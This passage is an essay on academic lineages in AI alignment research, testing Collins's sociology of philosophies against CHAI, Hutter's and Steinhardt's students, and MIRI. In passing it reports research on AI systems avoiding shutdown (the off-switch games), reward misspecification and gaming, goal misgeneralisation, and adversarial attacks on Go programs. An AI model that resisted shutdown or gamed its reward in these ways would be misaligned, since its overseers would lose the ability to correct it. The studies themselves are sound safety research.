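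In the same figures, ties to disciples also rise with rank, from 0.4 for the minor philosophers to 4.0 for the greatest. Philosophers may owe some of their fame to disciples, but they can hardly have learned their craft from them. So we would expect fame and good records to raise the number of ties even without any transmission. The kind of contact matters more to Collins's argument, but the difference there is smaller. Of the 28 philosophers in the top two groups, 18 (64%) had ties to someone else in those groups, compared with 33 of the 68 (48%) in the group below. With so few people, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

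Work produced within a lineage may also survive better than the work of solitary thinkers. *Attribution Bias in Philosophical Knowledge Graphs* (2026) notes that in Collins's own theory a network's survival depends on the patrons, monasteries and other institutions that support it and preserve its texts. A philosopher with a school had pupils to copy the manuscripts, whereas a brilliant loner's work might have disappeared within a generation. The histories would then contain few loners even if there had once been many.

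Standard histories also leave out well-connected people who never became famous, whom we need for comparison. Sangiacomo and Beers studied a large collection of early modern letters and found that some women philosophers now outside the canon worked in the same network as several canonical authors. Anyone who started from the standard histories would overlook these women and overestimate how reliably good connections lead to fame.

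Living researchers leave better records, but the bias remains. Sun and colleagues took their pairs from an online database, the Academic Family Tree. Readers of *The “Academic Great Gatsby Curve” in Philosophy* noticed that the database listed only 20 students for the political philosopher John Rawls, at least 15 of whom had become leading figures, and that it omitted at least one student. Rawls taught too early to be in the study, and the records may be more complete for later years. If they are not, the study overstates how often successful mentors have successful students.

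### Does the theory explain motivation?

Goodman (2001), in *What Collins's The Sociology of Philosophies Says about Sociological Theory*, admires Collins's account of rivalry between schools but objects that Collins ignores how people interpret their encounters and so relies on a vague idea of emotion. Two students might hear the same harsh criticism from a famous teacher, and one might take it as a sign of respect while the other gives up. To predict who gains energy from a teacher, we would need to know how each student interpreted their encounters.

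Lundberg adds that Collins never observes emotional energy. The book contains no close study of diaries, letters or conferences that might show philosophers inspiring one another. Collins says the historical record is too thin for this kind of research, but he later notes that documents become plentiful from the eighteenth century onwards. In 1981 he had also written that claims about society remain tentative until someone grounds them in a sample of real encounters. By this standard, his explanation of why lineages form is still a hypothesis, even if his maps of them are good. The evidence should be easier to gather in alignment research, where most researchers are alive and many have given long interviews about their careers.

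Michèle Lamont, a sociologist who studies how academics judge quality, thinks Collins overrates personal ties. In *Three questions for a big book*, Lamont (2001) argues that greatness in philosophy also requires commitment to the "transcendent values" of intellectual work, though this commitment is not enough on its own. We might take these values to include finding the truth whether or not anyone is paying attention. Her objection may be stronger for alignment research than for philosophy, because many people enter the field out of worry about what AI could do. That worry might keep a researcher going through a period of obscurity that, on Collins's account, would drain most people's energy.

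Lamont also says that Collins neglects how the size of a field affects his law of small numbers. A field that has grown from dozens of people to thousands may be able to support more than six rival positions, or split into subfields with their own positions. If so, students have less reason to break with their teachers.

### Collins against Burt

Ronald Burt, an American sociologist, has a theory of networks that implies different advice for students. In *Social Origins of Good Ideas*, he calls Collins's book a "magisterial example" of tracing ideas to the social structure around the people who had them. But he thinks people often gain an advantage by connecting separate groups. *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital* contrasts networks in which everyone knows everyone else with networks that have gaps, or "structural holes", between groups. A broker, who connects groups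 across such a gap, hears things that each group knows and the other does not, and can combine them. On this theory, an alignment researcher with friends among both economists and machine learning engineers might do better than one who knows every leading figure in a single laboratory.

One researcher tested the two theories against each other using co-authorships and acknowledgements in two leading journals. Dense ties of the kind Collins emphasises were the better predictor of creative success in financial economics, while brokerage of the kind Burt emphasises was the better predictor in research on language, speech and hearing. The researcher suggested that the two fields encourage different kinds of creativity. This may be right, but two fields are too few to check it. The test also provides little evidence about teachers, because co-authors and people thanked in acknowledgements are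 often colleagues whom a researcher met after becoming successful.

Aral and Van Alstyne (2011) offer another possible explanation in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, a study of email at an executive recruiting firm. They found that ties between distant groups can bring in less new information than close ties. People far apart in a network usually communicate less, so a close colleague may pass on more news by talking more often, even if much of what they say is repetition. Close ties should therefore be most valuable where knowledge goes out of date quickly.

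Much of alignment research is like that, which favours daily contact with a strong group. But someone trying to bring in a method from biology or economics would need the kind of ties that Burt describes. To tell which pattern is more common, we need to know both whether leading researchers had eminent teachers and whether the people they learned from early on already knew one another.

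## The Center for Human-Compatible AI and other university groups

One chain of teachers in alignment research is as long as many of Collins's. It starts with the psychologist David Rumelhart, who helped develop the standard method for training neural networks. Rumelhart supervised Michael Jordan, who became a leading figure in machine learning at Berkeley. Jordan supervised Andrew Ng, Ng supervised Pieter Abbeel at Stanford, and Abbeel was one of Dylan Hadfield-Menell's three advisers at CHAI. Hadfield-Menell now runs a group at MIT, where he advised Stephen Casper, according to MIT CSAIL's *Stephen Montes Casper*. Casper has since become an assistant professor at Harvard Kennedy School.

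All five links in this chain are between a doctoral advisor and a student, but only Hadfield-Menell and Casper have made alignment their main subject. Jordan and Ng have both publicly dismissed fears of superintelligent machines. The earlier advisors in this chain may have passed on skill in machine learning, but not an interest in alignment.

### How one idea changed hands

CHAI's best-known line of work began with Ng and Stuart Russell. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the machine learns by trial and error how to maximize it. Ng and Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), looking for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards under which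 the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. Ng was a doctoral student at Berkeley at about this time, but his adviser was Jordan, not Russell.

Abbeel took up the method as Ng's student. In 2004 he and Ng showed that a machine can match an expert without finding the expert's exact reward. They described each situation by a list of features, such as a car's speed and lane, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of these. If the machine's behaviour produces the same average features as the expert's, it earns the same reward whatever the weights are. The aim at this stage was to make robots more skilful, and according to CHAI, Abbeel's algorithms for learning from experts enabled helicopter stunts that only exceptional human pilots can perform.

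In 2016, Hadfield-Menell applied the method to alignment in a paper with Russell, Abbeel and Anca Dragan on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The paper describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but at first only the person knows what it is. A robot using the older method might watch someone make coffee and learn to want coffee for itself, whereas a robot in this game would learn to get coffee for the person. The person also has a reason to teach the robot instead of acting as usual, and CHAI's *Spotlights* suggests that robots would probably learn significantly faster this way.

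The same four researchers published the off-switch game in 2017. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average if the person stops the plan only when it is bad. So a robot that is unsure what the person wants does best to leave the off switch alone.

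This result depends on the person's judgment and on how the robot was programmed. If the person chose wrongly 40% of the time, waiting would be worth only 2, the same as acting immediately. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a robot may ignore the switch if its programmers made a mistake in setting up its beliefs about what people might want.

Each adviser had worked on related problems before these papers. Russell had helped invent inverse reinforcement learning, and Abbeel had used it on real machines. Dragan had written her doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon on robots whose movements make their goals easy to guess. Hadfield-Menell had come to Berkeley from MIT, where he did a master's degree with the roboticists Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, and CHAI reports that he turned his research towards AI safety at Berkeley.

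This is the best evidence at CHAI that teachers changed a student's direction. It is weaker evidence that he needed them to teach him in person, because the methods he combined were already in print. But he might have struggled elsewhere to get daily access to three people who each knew a different part of the problem and were willing to work on it together.

Russell then made the student's game the basis of the whole centre's research. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, calls it an "assistance game" and contrasts it with the "standard model" of AI, in which the machine has a fixed, known objective. In the new model, the machine's objective is to help people get the future they prefer, but it is uncertain what future that is and treats their behaviour as evidence. Much of the influence here ran from student to teacher, whereas Collins describes pupils who carry a teacher's ideas forward.

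Other students adapted the game, whose earlier solutions had assumed that the person and the robot were perfectly rational and could coordinate in advance. Jaime Fernández Fisac, Vael Gates, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modelled the person as trying to teach and the robot as a learner that takes this into account. According to CHAI, this produced more competent robot collaborators. Smitha Milli, then an undergraduate, worked with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell on when a robot should disobey, since people sometimes give orders that go against their own preferences.

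### The same idea in 2025 and 2026

Three papers from 2025 revisit the idea. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues including Russell, removes the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. A person with less information may switch off an AI whose plan would have helped. Garber and his colleagues found that even an AI that shares a rational person's goals will therefore sometimes do better by avoiding shutdown.

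This seriously limits the 2017 result, because we would most want a working off switch for systems that know things we don't. Russell co-wrote both papers. In a science, a teacher can help write the correction and share the credit, whereas the philosophers Collins describes made their names by opposing their teachers.

Cassidy Laidlaw, a CHAI doctoral student, worked on a more practical problem: assistance games are very hard to solve at any realistic size. He presented a method called AssistanceZero at CHAI's 2025 workshop. An AI assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible designs the person wants. The assistant predicts what the person will do and want, then uses those predictions to plan ahead. In a study with human players, it reduced the number of actions they needed.

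At MIT, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, in which nobody lists the possible goals beforehand. A language model proposes goals in plain language during a conversation and estimates how likely each one is. Co-author Andreea Bobu is another former student of Dragan's.

Assistance games are now a small part of what Hadfield-Menell's group does. The Algorithmic Alignment Group lists eight papers from 2025, and only this one has the idea in its title. Casper is an author of six of the others, on subjects such as tampering with models to test them and managing the risks of models that anyone can download. Hadfield-Menell says the group also studies the internals of AI systems and the social structures needed to oversee them.

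Rohin Shah began his doctorate in program synthesis, the automatic writing of software, and joined CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that AI safety was important. CHAI names Dragan, Abbeel and Russell as his advisers, the same three who advised Hadfield-Menell. With them he studied ways for an AI to learn what users intend. He also started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary of other people's research, and now leads Google DeepMind's main alignment group. His interest in AI safety didn't come from his advisers, but they may have taught him how to work on it.

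Adam Gleave is best known for work on robustness. While Gleave was a doctoral student under Russell, he and his colleagues showed that one game-playing AI can make another fail by behaving in a seemingly random way. Gleave and other CHAI researchers later used a related approach against Go programs that play better than any human. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) describes the winning strategy as a silly one that no human would fall for.

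### CHAI's graduates

CHAI's web pages list its less well-known graduates as well as Shah, Gleave and Hadfield-Menell. The alumni page lists 15 doctoral students, and other CHAI pages add Scott Emmons, Paria Rashidinejad and Andrea Bajcsy. BAIR (2026), the showcase of Berkeley's AI laboratory, adds Hanlin Zhu and Niklas Lauffer, and *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026) adds Jessy Lin. That makes 21 people, shown here by the latest job that they or their institutions have published.

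| Destination | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 4 | Michael Dennis, Scott Emmons, Niklas Lauffer, Rohin Shah |
| OpenAI | 3 | Sam Toyer, Olivia Watkins, Hanlin Zhu |
| Other companies | 3 | Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Smitha Milli (Meta) |
| AI safety nonprofits | 5 | Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS), Vael Gates and Adam Gleave (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) |
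| Universities | 5 | Andrea Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Paria Rashidinejad (Southern California), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) |
| Not published | 1 | Jessy Lin |

The Gilbert in this table is the same sociologist who criticised Collins's account of Kierkegaard.

The total is approximate because CHAI's page does not record whether Filan and Chan finished their degrees and still lists Erik Jenner as a current student. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names Jenner among Google DeepMind's safety researchers. CHAI's 2022 report also counts six students who completed doctorates in 18 months, but one of the six destinations belongs to Karthika Mohan, who was a postdoctoral researcher.

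If we measure eminence by leadership of an alignment organisation or research group, four of the 21 (19%) clearly qualify: Gleave, Hadfield-Menell, Hendrycks and Shah. Including Bajcsy, Fisac and Sadigh, who run university groups mainly in robotics, would raise the share to a third. Either share is high for a doctoral programme, but the usual outcome is still a good research job rather than a leadership position in the field.

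Russell advised at least ten of the 21, but not all of them. Fisac did his doctoral work with Shankar Sastry, Claire Tomlin and Dragan, according to Robohub's *Safe Robot Learning on Hardware with Jaime Fernández Fisac* (2019). The psychologist Tom Griffiths advised Gates, and Abbeel and Trevor Darrell advised Watkins. Five of the 21, including Hadfield-Menell and Shah, had started their doctorates before Russell founded CHAI in 2016, so crediting CHAI with all of the group's successes partly means crediting it with recruiting good students who were already at Berkeley.

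Many had other eminent teachers before they arrived. Gleave had worked at Cambridge with Zoubin Ghahramani, a leading machine learning researcher, and Chan had worked with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his studies of forecasting. These earlier ties make it harder to test what later teachers passed on to them. They also suggest strong selection, because students who find one eminent teacher early are likely to find another.

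The best comparison group would be Berkeley students of similar ability who had other advisers. BAIR's 2026 showcase, which profiles 37 people, is a start. Both of the students Russell advised are going to leading AI companies, Zhu to OpenAI and Lauffer to Google DeepMind. At least two of the other 35 are too, Lisa Dunlap to Anthropic and Xiuyu Li to xAI. But two students are too few to establish anything about Russell, and many of the others work on robots or medicine, so they would have had less reason to apply to these companies.

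Joining such a company also doesn't necessarily mean doing alignment research. Lauffer has studied the safety risks of AI agents that interact with each other, while Zhu's dissertation is about understanding and improving the reasoning of language models, which mostly makes them more capable. Both had Russell, the field's most prominent professor, as one of two advisers, but his students may choose other subjects.

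### The students' students

Five CHAI graduates now work at universities, where they can supervise doctorates themselves. Fisac directs Princeton's Safe Robotics Laboratory, where Zixu Zhang defended a doctorate in April 2026 (Safe Robotics Lab). Fisac now also studies how AI systems can avoid harming people in conversation, which extends his work on robots that share a road or a room with people. Sadigh supervised Erdem Bıyık at Stanford, and Bıyık now has a post at the University of Southern California.

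People in this lineage often return to where it began. Bıyık worked at CHAI under Russell and Dragan before taking that post. Casper had worked with CHAI before he became Hadfield-Menell's student, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Casper*. Julian Yocum earned his first degrees at MIT, where Hadfield-Menell advised him, and then went to CHAI for his doctorate. The teachers already knew one another well, as in the dense networks Collins describes. Burt would expect a newcomer to such a group to hear the same ideas several times.

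People who are not professors do much of the teaching at CHAI. Garber came as an intern to work with Emmons on games in which the AI sees more than the person, and their off-switch paper followed. Alexandra Souly worked with Toyer on a test of how well AI systems learn values, and Martín Soto worked with Lauffer. Filan also supervised Nanda. A family tree of doctoral supervisors would omit all of these relationships, although an intern may learn more from a student at the next desk than from the professor.

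Shah and Dragan now work on safety at Google DeepMind, where *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also lists Tom Everitt. Everitt belongs to a different lineage, which began in Switzerland and Australia.

### Marcus Hutter's students

Most teachers in the other university chains were working on something else when they trained their students.

| Teacher | Students | Teacher's main subject at the time |
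|---|---|---|
| Marcus Hutter | Shane Legg, Jan Leike, Tom Everitt | The mathematics of general intelligence, with some alignment research by Everitt's time |
| Percy Liang | Jacob Steinhardt | Language processing and reliable machine learning |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Dan Hendrycks, Collin Burns, Alexander Pan | Alignment and reliable machine learning |
| Umesh Vazirani | Scott Aaronson, Paul Christiano | Algorithms and quantum computing |
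| Geoffrey Hinton | Ilya Sutskever | Neural networks |
| Yoshua Bengio, with others | David Krueger | Neural networks |

Hutter, who has a doctorate in particle physics, is best known for AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but its definition is exact enough for researchers to prove theorems about it.

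Legg was Hutter's student in Lugano. In his 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, he used the same concepts to define intelligence. An agent's score is the sum, over all such environments, of 2^(−K) × V, where V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment and K is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment. Simpler environments count for more. The thesis also discusses the dangers of superintelligent machines. In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind, which employs alignment researchers.

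Leike and Everitt studied under Hutter at the Australian National University. Leike's 2016 thesis was about the theory of reinforcement learning. One of its results, published with Hutter, shows that AIXI's behaviour depends on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. With an unlucky choice of language, AIXI may never explore, because it expects any departure from its current behaviour to end in disaster. The claim that AIXI is optimal therefore depends on an arbitrary choice. As with Russell's off-switch game, the student found a serious weakness in the teacher's best-known idea, and the teacher co-authored the paper.

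Leike then moved from this kind of theory to experiments on training AI with human feedback, and later worked on alignment at OpenAI. He became eminent for work quite unlike his teacher's, as Collins would predict. But this could be explained equally well by the experimental side of the field growing quickly and having more jobs.

Everitt, whose thesis is called *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, stayed closer to the original subject and applied it to alignment. In 2016 he and Hutter worked with Mayank Daswani and Filan on whether an AI would rewrite its own goals. An agent that judges each possible future by whatever goals it will have then would give itself a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy. According to *Spotlights*, they found that an agent avoids this only if it anticipates the effects of changing itself and judges the future by its current goals.

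Filan therefore worked with Hutter before or around the time he became Russell's student. If Hutter mentored him, Nanda's lineage traces back to both Hutter and Russell, but one joint paper isn't enough to show that he did.

### From Percy Liang to Steinhardt's students

Jacob Steinhardt did his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang, who works on language processing and on making machine learning reliable. Steinhardt's 2018 thesis was about learning from data that an adversary has partly corrupted. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Olah, Christiano and three others. The paper persuaded many machine learning researchers to take AI safety seriously, and it first made Steinhardt known in alignment research. Liang was not a co-author, and his influence is easier to see in the thesis than in the paper.

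Steinhardt now teaches at Berkeley, where his students, unlike him, had a supervisor who already worked on alignment. He and the security researcher Dawn Song advised Hendrycks, who went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Pan finished in 2026 with a dissertation called *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, according to *Ph.D. Dissertations*. In a 2022 paper with Steinhardt, he had studied what happens when the reward a programmer specifies differs slightly from what the programmer wants. In one simulation, a system rewarded for a high average traffic speed learned to stop cars from joining the motorway.

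In 2022, Burns wrote his best-known student paper with Steinhardt, Dan Klein and Haotian Ye, on finding a language model's beliefs without using its answers. Their method gives the model a statement and its negation, then searches the network's internal activity for a pattern that behaves like a probability of truth, with the two values adding up to one. Across six models and ten sets of questions, it was on average four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. Burns left for OpenAI's alignment effort soon afterwards.

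This is the kind of lineage Collins has in mind, since student and teacher are both eminent in the same young field. It also shows how common it can be to have an eminent ancestor. Liang's advisers at Berkeley were Klein and Michael Jordan, so Steinhardt's students descend from Jordan, as Hadfield-Menell does. Gleave does too, because Ghahramani was Jordan's doctoral student. Bengio was a postdoctoral researcher under Jordan.

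Jordan has supervised dozens of doctoral students, many of whom became professors with large groups of their own, so a great many ordinary machine learning researchers must also be his academic descendants. Descent from Jordan is therefore almost no evidence about why someone succeeded, as with the indirect links between Collins's composers.

### Teachers who came to alignment after their students

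Vazirani, a theorist at Berkeley, was a student of Turing Award winner Manuel Blum. Vazirani is known for his work on algorithms and his early work on what quantum computers could do. He supervised Aaronson, whose 2004 thesis was about the limits of computation in the physical world, and later Christiano.

Christiano's 2017 thesis is about learning from many people's recommendations when some of them are dishonest. This is clearly relevant to alignment, where a system might have to learn from sources it cannot trust. But Christiano had already been writing about alignment for years, and Vazirani had not worked on it. If Vazirani taught him anything that helped, it was probably how to turn a vague worry into a problem with a provable answer.

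Selection is at least as good an explanation. Christiano had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad before university. As an undergraduate at MIT, he co-wrote a prize-winning paper on a classic network-flow problem and another with Aaronson on money that quantum physics would make impossible to forge. Any theorist would have wanted him as a student. Aaronson, who had probably taught him more about research at that stage than Vazirani had, took up alignment only in 2022, when he went on leave to OpenAI. Christiano had started working on alignment about ten years before either teacher could have introduced him to it.

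Hinton and Sutskever are a similar case. Sutskever's 2013 thesis at Toronto was about training recurrent neural networks, which process sequences such as text. A year earlier, he, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky had built the image-recognition system that made neural networks the dominant approach to AI. Hinton has since won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, but he began to warn regularly about losing control of AI only in 2023, when he left Google. By then Sutskever was about to co-lead an alignment team at OpenAI. Hinton was an eminent teacher of computer science, but his later fame as a critic of AI should not be treated as something he passed on.

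Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, also turned to AI safety in 2023. He has since led the International AI Safety Report, which Casper helped write, and founded LawZero, a nonprofit to develop safer kinds of AI. His group in Montreal had already trained at least one alignment researcher, David Krueger, although its main interest at the time was making neural networks learn better. Krueger did his graduate work there with Bengio, Aaron Courville and Roland Memisevic.

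Krueger then started an alignment group at Cambridge before returning to Montreal. In 2022 he, Joar Skalse and colleagues studied when a simplified reward is safe to use, meaning that improving a system's score on it never lowers the system's score on the true reward. They proved that with no limits on the system's behavior, this holds only in trivial cases, such as when one of the rewards is the same whatever the system does. The same year Krueger's student Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a video game where the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

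## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky never went to high school or university, and nobody supervised his research. He still founded MIRI and wrote many of the arguments that drew other people into the field. This makes the institute the hardest case for the lineage theory. Collins could explain Yudkowsky only by showing that books, or the people he argued with, took the place of a teacher.

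### Books and mailing lists

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky traced his career to a library copy of Vernor Vinge's *True Names*. He was writing to a mailing list for Extropians, who were enthusiasts for life extension and mind uploading. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that history would pass beyond human understanding once minds greater than ours existed. Yudkowsky recalled thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." In 1998 he was still sure that such minds would be ethical, but no longer sure that they would leave us alive. He became seriously worried only some years later, after finding mistakes in his own optimism.

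He also knew I. J. Good from print. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, setting off an "intelligence explosion".

*Probability Theory* by E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who died in 1998, changed how Yudkowsky worked. Until he read it, according to his essay *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008), he had been collecting clever techniques for building an AI. Jaynes would calculate a result in several ways, show that every legitimate method gave the same answer, and find the faulty step behind each rival answer. Yudkowsky decided that his own theories fell far short of this standard and threw them out. He seems to have acquired from reading the kind of higher standards that Zuckerman's laureates said they acquired by working beside a master. The evidence is his own recollection,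 and he warns in the essay that he often can't remember the order of events in his life.

Yudkowsky also read Judea Pearl's textbook on probabilistic reasoning, which he thought could save a researcher from wasting a career. Unlike Mohan, he did not study under Pearl.

Yudkowsky's personal ties at this stage were mostly with people he met online. When a web page mentioned surprising experiments on human judgment, he emailed its author to ask if they were real, and the author sent him a scan of a 1973 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Yudkowsky couldn't easily use a university library and used to joke that anything not online wasn't worth reading. This annoyed Emil Gilliam, who knew him from a mailing list. Gilliam recalls in a comment on *My Bayesian Enlightenment* that he bought Yudkowsky a book on the psychology of judgment as his donation to the institute. These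 people helped him find things to read, but none of them taught him to do research.

Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom were closer to colleagues of Yudkowsky. Hanson, an economist, wrote for the same blog as Yudkowsky, and in 2008 the two argued there about whether one small project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the economy. They discussed an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves its own tools so quickly that it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something comparable to the invention of brains. MIRI later published the debate as a book. Bostrom, a philosopher who later directed an institute at Oxford, had also been on the Extropians' list. He and Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI together, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses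 several of Yudkowsky's ideas.

Collins gives rivals and friends almost as large a role as teachers, and Yudkowsky had good rivals and friends. But he had no eminent teacher in any neighbouring subject, and he seems to have learned who held which view mainly by reading the arguments of people who lived elsewhere. His case is therefore evidence against the lineage theory and against Collins's claim that email can't replace meeting in person. He is only one founder, though, and he may have been unusually independent even among self-educated people.

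### Workshops and summer programmes

Marcello Herreshoff, a young mathematician, was one of Yudkowsky's first research collaborators. In *The Level Above Mine* (2008), Yudkowsky describes asking Herreshoff if he knew anyone with much more natural intelligence than Yudkowsky. Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway, whom he had met at a summer camp. Yudkowsky was disappointed, but he wrote in the same essay that one of his main reasons for writing was the hope that "some younger mind" would read him and overtake him.

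In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff published a paper on what they called tiling agents. Suppose an AI wants to build a successor that acts only on plans it can prove are safe. To approve the successor, the AI has to accept that whatever the successor proves is true. But a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 implies that a mathematical system that could show this about all its own proofs could prove anything, including falsehoods. The AI can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation has to use a weaker system than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions, and other researchers at MIRI worked on the problem for the next decade.

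MIRI turned from public outreach to mathematics in 2013, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki. It began holding regular workshops, where a small group of mathematicians and programmers spent several days on its open problems. From 2015, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit closely tied to MIRI that taught techniques for clearer thinking, also ran summer fellows programmes for MIRI. The programmes also helped MIRI find people to hire. They usually lasted a few weeks, much less than the twelve weeks at MATS, so attending one is not enough to establish a teacher tie.

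Nate Soares joined MIRI after attending one of its workshops. He was a programmer at Google with degrees in computer science and economics when he read Yudkowsky's blog posts, and in August 2013 he began teaching himself mathematical logic. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity* (2014), Soares reports that he studied for slightly less than 500 hours over 18 weeks, mostly before and after work. He read seven textbooks, finishing five, and did the exercises. When he got stuck, he restated the problem in his own words or asked about it on a public website. MIRI then invited him to the first two days of its December workshop and said he could stay longer if things went well. He stayed and helped Benja Fallenstein find a new result about tiling agents. MIRI hired him full time early in 2014 and made him executive director in 2015.

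Soares concluded that there was "no magic to it", and that a determined person could learn the mathematics from books in a reasonable time. His account is good evidence that a person can learn without a teacher, at least up to the point where research begins. But he had always been strong at mathematics, and he wrote his best-known papers after joining MIRI, where he could work with Fallenstein and Yudkowsky every day. He had a teacher before his major work only if we count those two as teachers rather than colleagues.

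Other members of the team had conventional training. MIRI's most admired mathematical paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), is by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor. It shows how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A probability of 60% works like a price of 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. The method adjusts these prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and Critch both had doctorates in mathematics, so the paper isn't evidence of what people can do without academic teachers.

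### Could anyone teach Yudkowsky's way of thinking?

By 2022 Yudkowsky had largely given up hope of a successor. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He writes that he worked these out unprompted, and that other researchers seem to notice a fatal difficulty only after he has persuaded them of it. He says of the ability to notice such difficulties unaided, "I do not know how to train it into others." In his view, reading the list can't make someone a core alignment researcher, because such a person could have written it. He adds that he "tried really really hard" to replace himself before his health got worse.

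If this is right, the most important skill at MIRI was tacit knowledge that its holder could not pass on even in person, which would be a problem for both the lineage theory and its rivals. But the fact that no one else wrote a similar list is weak evidence. Paul Christiano replied that other researchers had no particular reason to write one, and that Yudkowsky's was mostly a collection of points people had made before. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* also doubted the claim about working unprompted, because it fits badly with Yudkowsky's own account of how he came to his views, in which Vinge's book was a prompt.

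In September 2022, Soares began mentoring a small team at MIRI. The first members were Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa, and others joined later. He wanted to teach them what MIRI calls deconfusion, turning a vague puzzle into a problem precise enough to work on. He talked to them for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. Kwa discussed the year with two LessWrong users, Bird Concept and Raemon, in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), and several teammates added their own accounts.

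Kwa describes the method as finding two intuitions that conflict, then testing them on concrete cases and trying to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. In one exercise about free will, a driver who passes a cliff feels able to swerve off it, yet in a deterministic universe the driver could not have done so. Kwa thought this was just a confusion about the word "could". He felt he had become more competent at the second step, but he never learned to find promising conflicts and didn't know how Soares did it.

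His teammates got more out of it. Jeremy Gillen said that he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, and particularly valued being told when his research was going wrong. As an example of what they practised, he describes starting with a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing its goal. Barnett noticed that the agent couldn't plan to gather evidence, so they changed the model, and then found that it had to predict its own future planning. This led them back to problems that MIRI had studied years before, and Gillen came to understand why MIRI had studied them.

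Barnett was disappointed with the results but thought the team had gained a picture of the alignment problem that no one could get from MIRI's publications alone. He could now often tell why Soares would expect a given proposal to fail. Hebbar said that without Soares he would not have found the research direction he was following.

This is some of the most direct evidence in the field that a mentor can pass on more than is in print, but it is weaker evidence that what Soares passed on was worth having. All four agreed, or at least did not dispute, that the team had solved no part of alignment, and Barnett's ability to predict Soares's objections does not show that the objections were correct. Kwa also pointed out that everyone's understanding might have improved that year because the whole field had more concrete research to learn from.

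The arrangement also made teaching difficult. Soares had said beforehand that he would have little time for mentoring, and nobody on the team had much research experience. Barnett thought they had lost months on work that Soares considered unpromising, perhaps because Soares wanted to see whether they would find good directions themselves. Gillen estimated that poor communication had slowed the project by about half, though he thought Soares had done a good job given his aims. If a student learned little from Soares, the reason may therefore have been too little teaching rather than that his skill can't be taught.

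### Secrecy and deference

Soares also withheld much of what he thought from his students. He and Yudkowsky believed that their way of thinking could help people build more powerful AI as well as align it, and feared that if other alignment researchers learned it, it would spread to companies such as OpenAI. Kwa's team could not share Soares's ideas without his permission. Because they were trying to absorb his way of thinking, they found it hard to tell their own ideas from his, and mostly shared nothing. Kwa thought the danger was too speculative to justify this secrecy, while Gillen found the rules basically reasonable.

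MIRI had been secretive for years before 2018, when it formally adopted a policy of keeping new research private by default. Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that managers told researchers not to ask one another about their projects, and that an executive would put people in touch if their work overlapped. A commenter on Hubinger's *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019) argued that the 2018 policy was meant to help researchers explore ideas more freely, because they didn't have to decide at once whether an idea was safe to publish.

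Secrecy should make a personal teacher more valuable, because outsiders can't read the work. But it also deprives students of criticism and a public record. Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard sooner what Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher, thought was wrong with it. Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI on the mathematics of agents, came to believe that secrecy slows research significantly because it cuts off feedback. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes a problem for other researchers too: in some areas, nobody outside MIRI knows what its staff tried or why it failed.

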